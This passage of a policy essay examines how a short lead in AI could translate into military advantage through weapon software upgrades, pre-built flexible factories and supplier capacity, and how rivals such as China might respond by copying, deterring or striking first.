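Hardware limits the gains. Software can't give a missile more fuel or a better radar, and older weapons may lack the computing power to run a modern AI model. Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition*, recommends modular designs with standard connections, partly because they are easier to modify. The military would also have to test each upgrade, since a fault in shared software could simultaneously disable every weapon that uses it. Weisiger expects a military AI, especially a new one, to have blind spots that a determined enemy would find.

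An advantage in software probably lasts about as long as the lead in AI, because the rival can upgrade its own weapons as soon as it catches up. The same upgrade is then worth more to the side with more weapons. If software makes every missile 20% more effective, a country with 1,000 missiles gains the equivalent of 200 more, and a country with 3,000 gains the equivalent of 600.

Upgrades are still the most practical of the three options for a side with an AI lead of three to eight months, because they require neither a new factory nor an untested superweapon.

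### Factories built before the design exists

Lavelle favors the remaining option, which is to build the factory first and then use AI to design something for it to make. Suppose a new missile needs 2 months of AI-assisted design, 10 of testing and approval, 18 to build a factory and 9 for the first parts to arrive, one after another. The figures are invented, though Jones gave 18 to 24 months as the minimum for expanding some existing plants. The total is 39 months. It falls to 21 if the factory already exists, and to 12 if the slow parts are also in stock. Twelve months is similar to what Anduril promised for the Barracuda, but longer than the current lead in AI.

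Anduril is investing $1 billion in Arsenal-1, a plant near Columbus, Ohio, with five million square feet of floor space, where it plans to make several different products. It can do so because its designs use commercial parts and ordinary manufacturing processes. A plant like this can switch from one airframe to another but not to casting rocket propellant or making seekers, so its owner has to guess what kind of weapon AI will design.

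Suppliers need spare capacity as well. Jensen wants the Pentagon and Congress to identify the 25 worst bottlenecks among sub-tier suppliers for the most important war plans, then pay for second sources, tooling and test equipment before a crisis. Under one program, the Pentagon invested $191 million in the rocket motor industry between December 2024 and May 2026, a fifth of what Anduril has budgeted for a single plant.

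Building arms-production capacity in advance would do more to help the United States catch up with China than to put it ahead. China's civilian industry already has many of the buildings, machine tools and robots that a flexible arms industry would need, and it adds nearly nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States does.

### Copy, deter or strike first

A build-up that takes years is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph new factories, and the Pentagon publishes how many missiles it wants to buy. A rival therefore has time to respond before most of the weapons arrive.

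Copying is the easiest response for a country with large factories. The United States took 18 months to develop its LUCAS drone from an Iranian design. China could copy an American weapon in the same way, and its AI would be good enough to help long before an American production line reached full speed. Copying is harder when the weapon depends on a material or manufacturing process that engineers can't work out from a captured example.

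A rival can also deter the leader from using the new weapons. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from the low 600s at the end of 2024, according to Air Force Times' *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). China began that expansion without an American breakthrough in AI, but the additional warheads would make such a breakthrough less useful. If a missile defense had a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping all of them would fall from 55% against 600 warheads to 37% against 1,000. China can also threaten to restrict exports of rare earths, which is a milder threat but can be directed at the American weapons build-up as well as at the use of the weapons.

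The most dangerous response is to attack before the weapons arrive. Jensen argues that low stockpiles already make this more tempting, because a rival may expect to suffer in the first 30 days of a war and then win as American missiles run out. An announced build-up could add to the temptation by giving the rival a deadline. If China's leaders believed in late 2026 that American stocks were low and would be much larger by 2030, they might see the years between as their best chance. But they would also have to weigh the danger of fighting a nuclear power, and a shortage of Patriot interceptors does not reduce that danger.

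Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to target a state's AI projects rather than its weapons. They propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers, to deter any of them from seeking dominance. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

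Weisiger thinks preventive attacks are unlikely as long as leaders understand that the first country to build advanced AI would gain little immediately. Long lead times support this view for missiles and drones, because a rival can watch the factories being built and doesn't need to bomb a data center on a guess. Lead times are much less reassuring about a cyberweapon, which would give no such warning. A rival that can't tell whether an American laboratory is working on a cyberweapon or on missiles and drones might prepare for the worse possibility.
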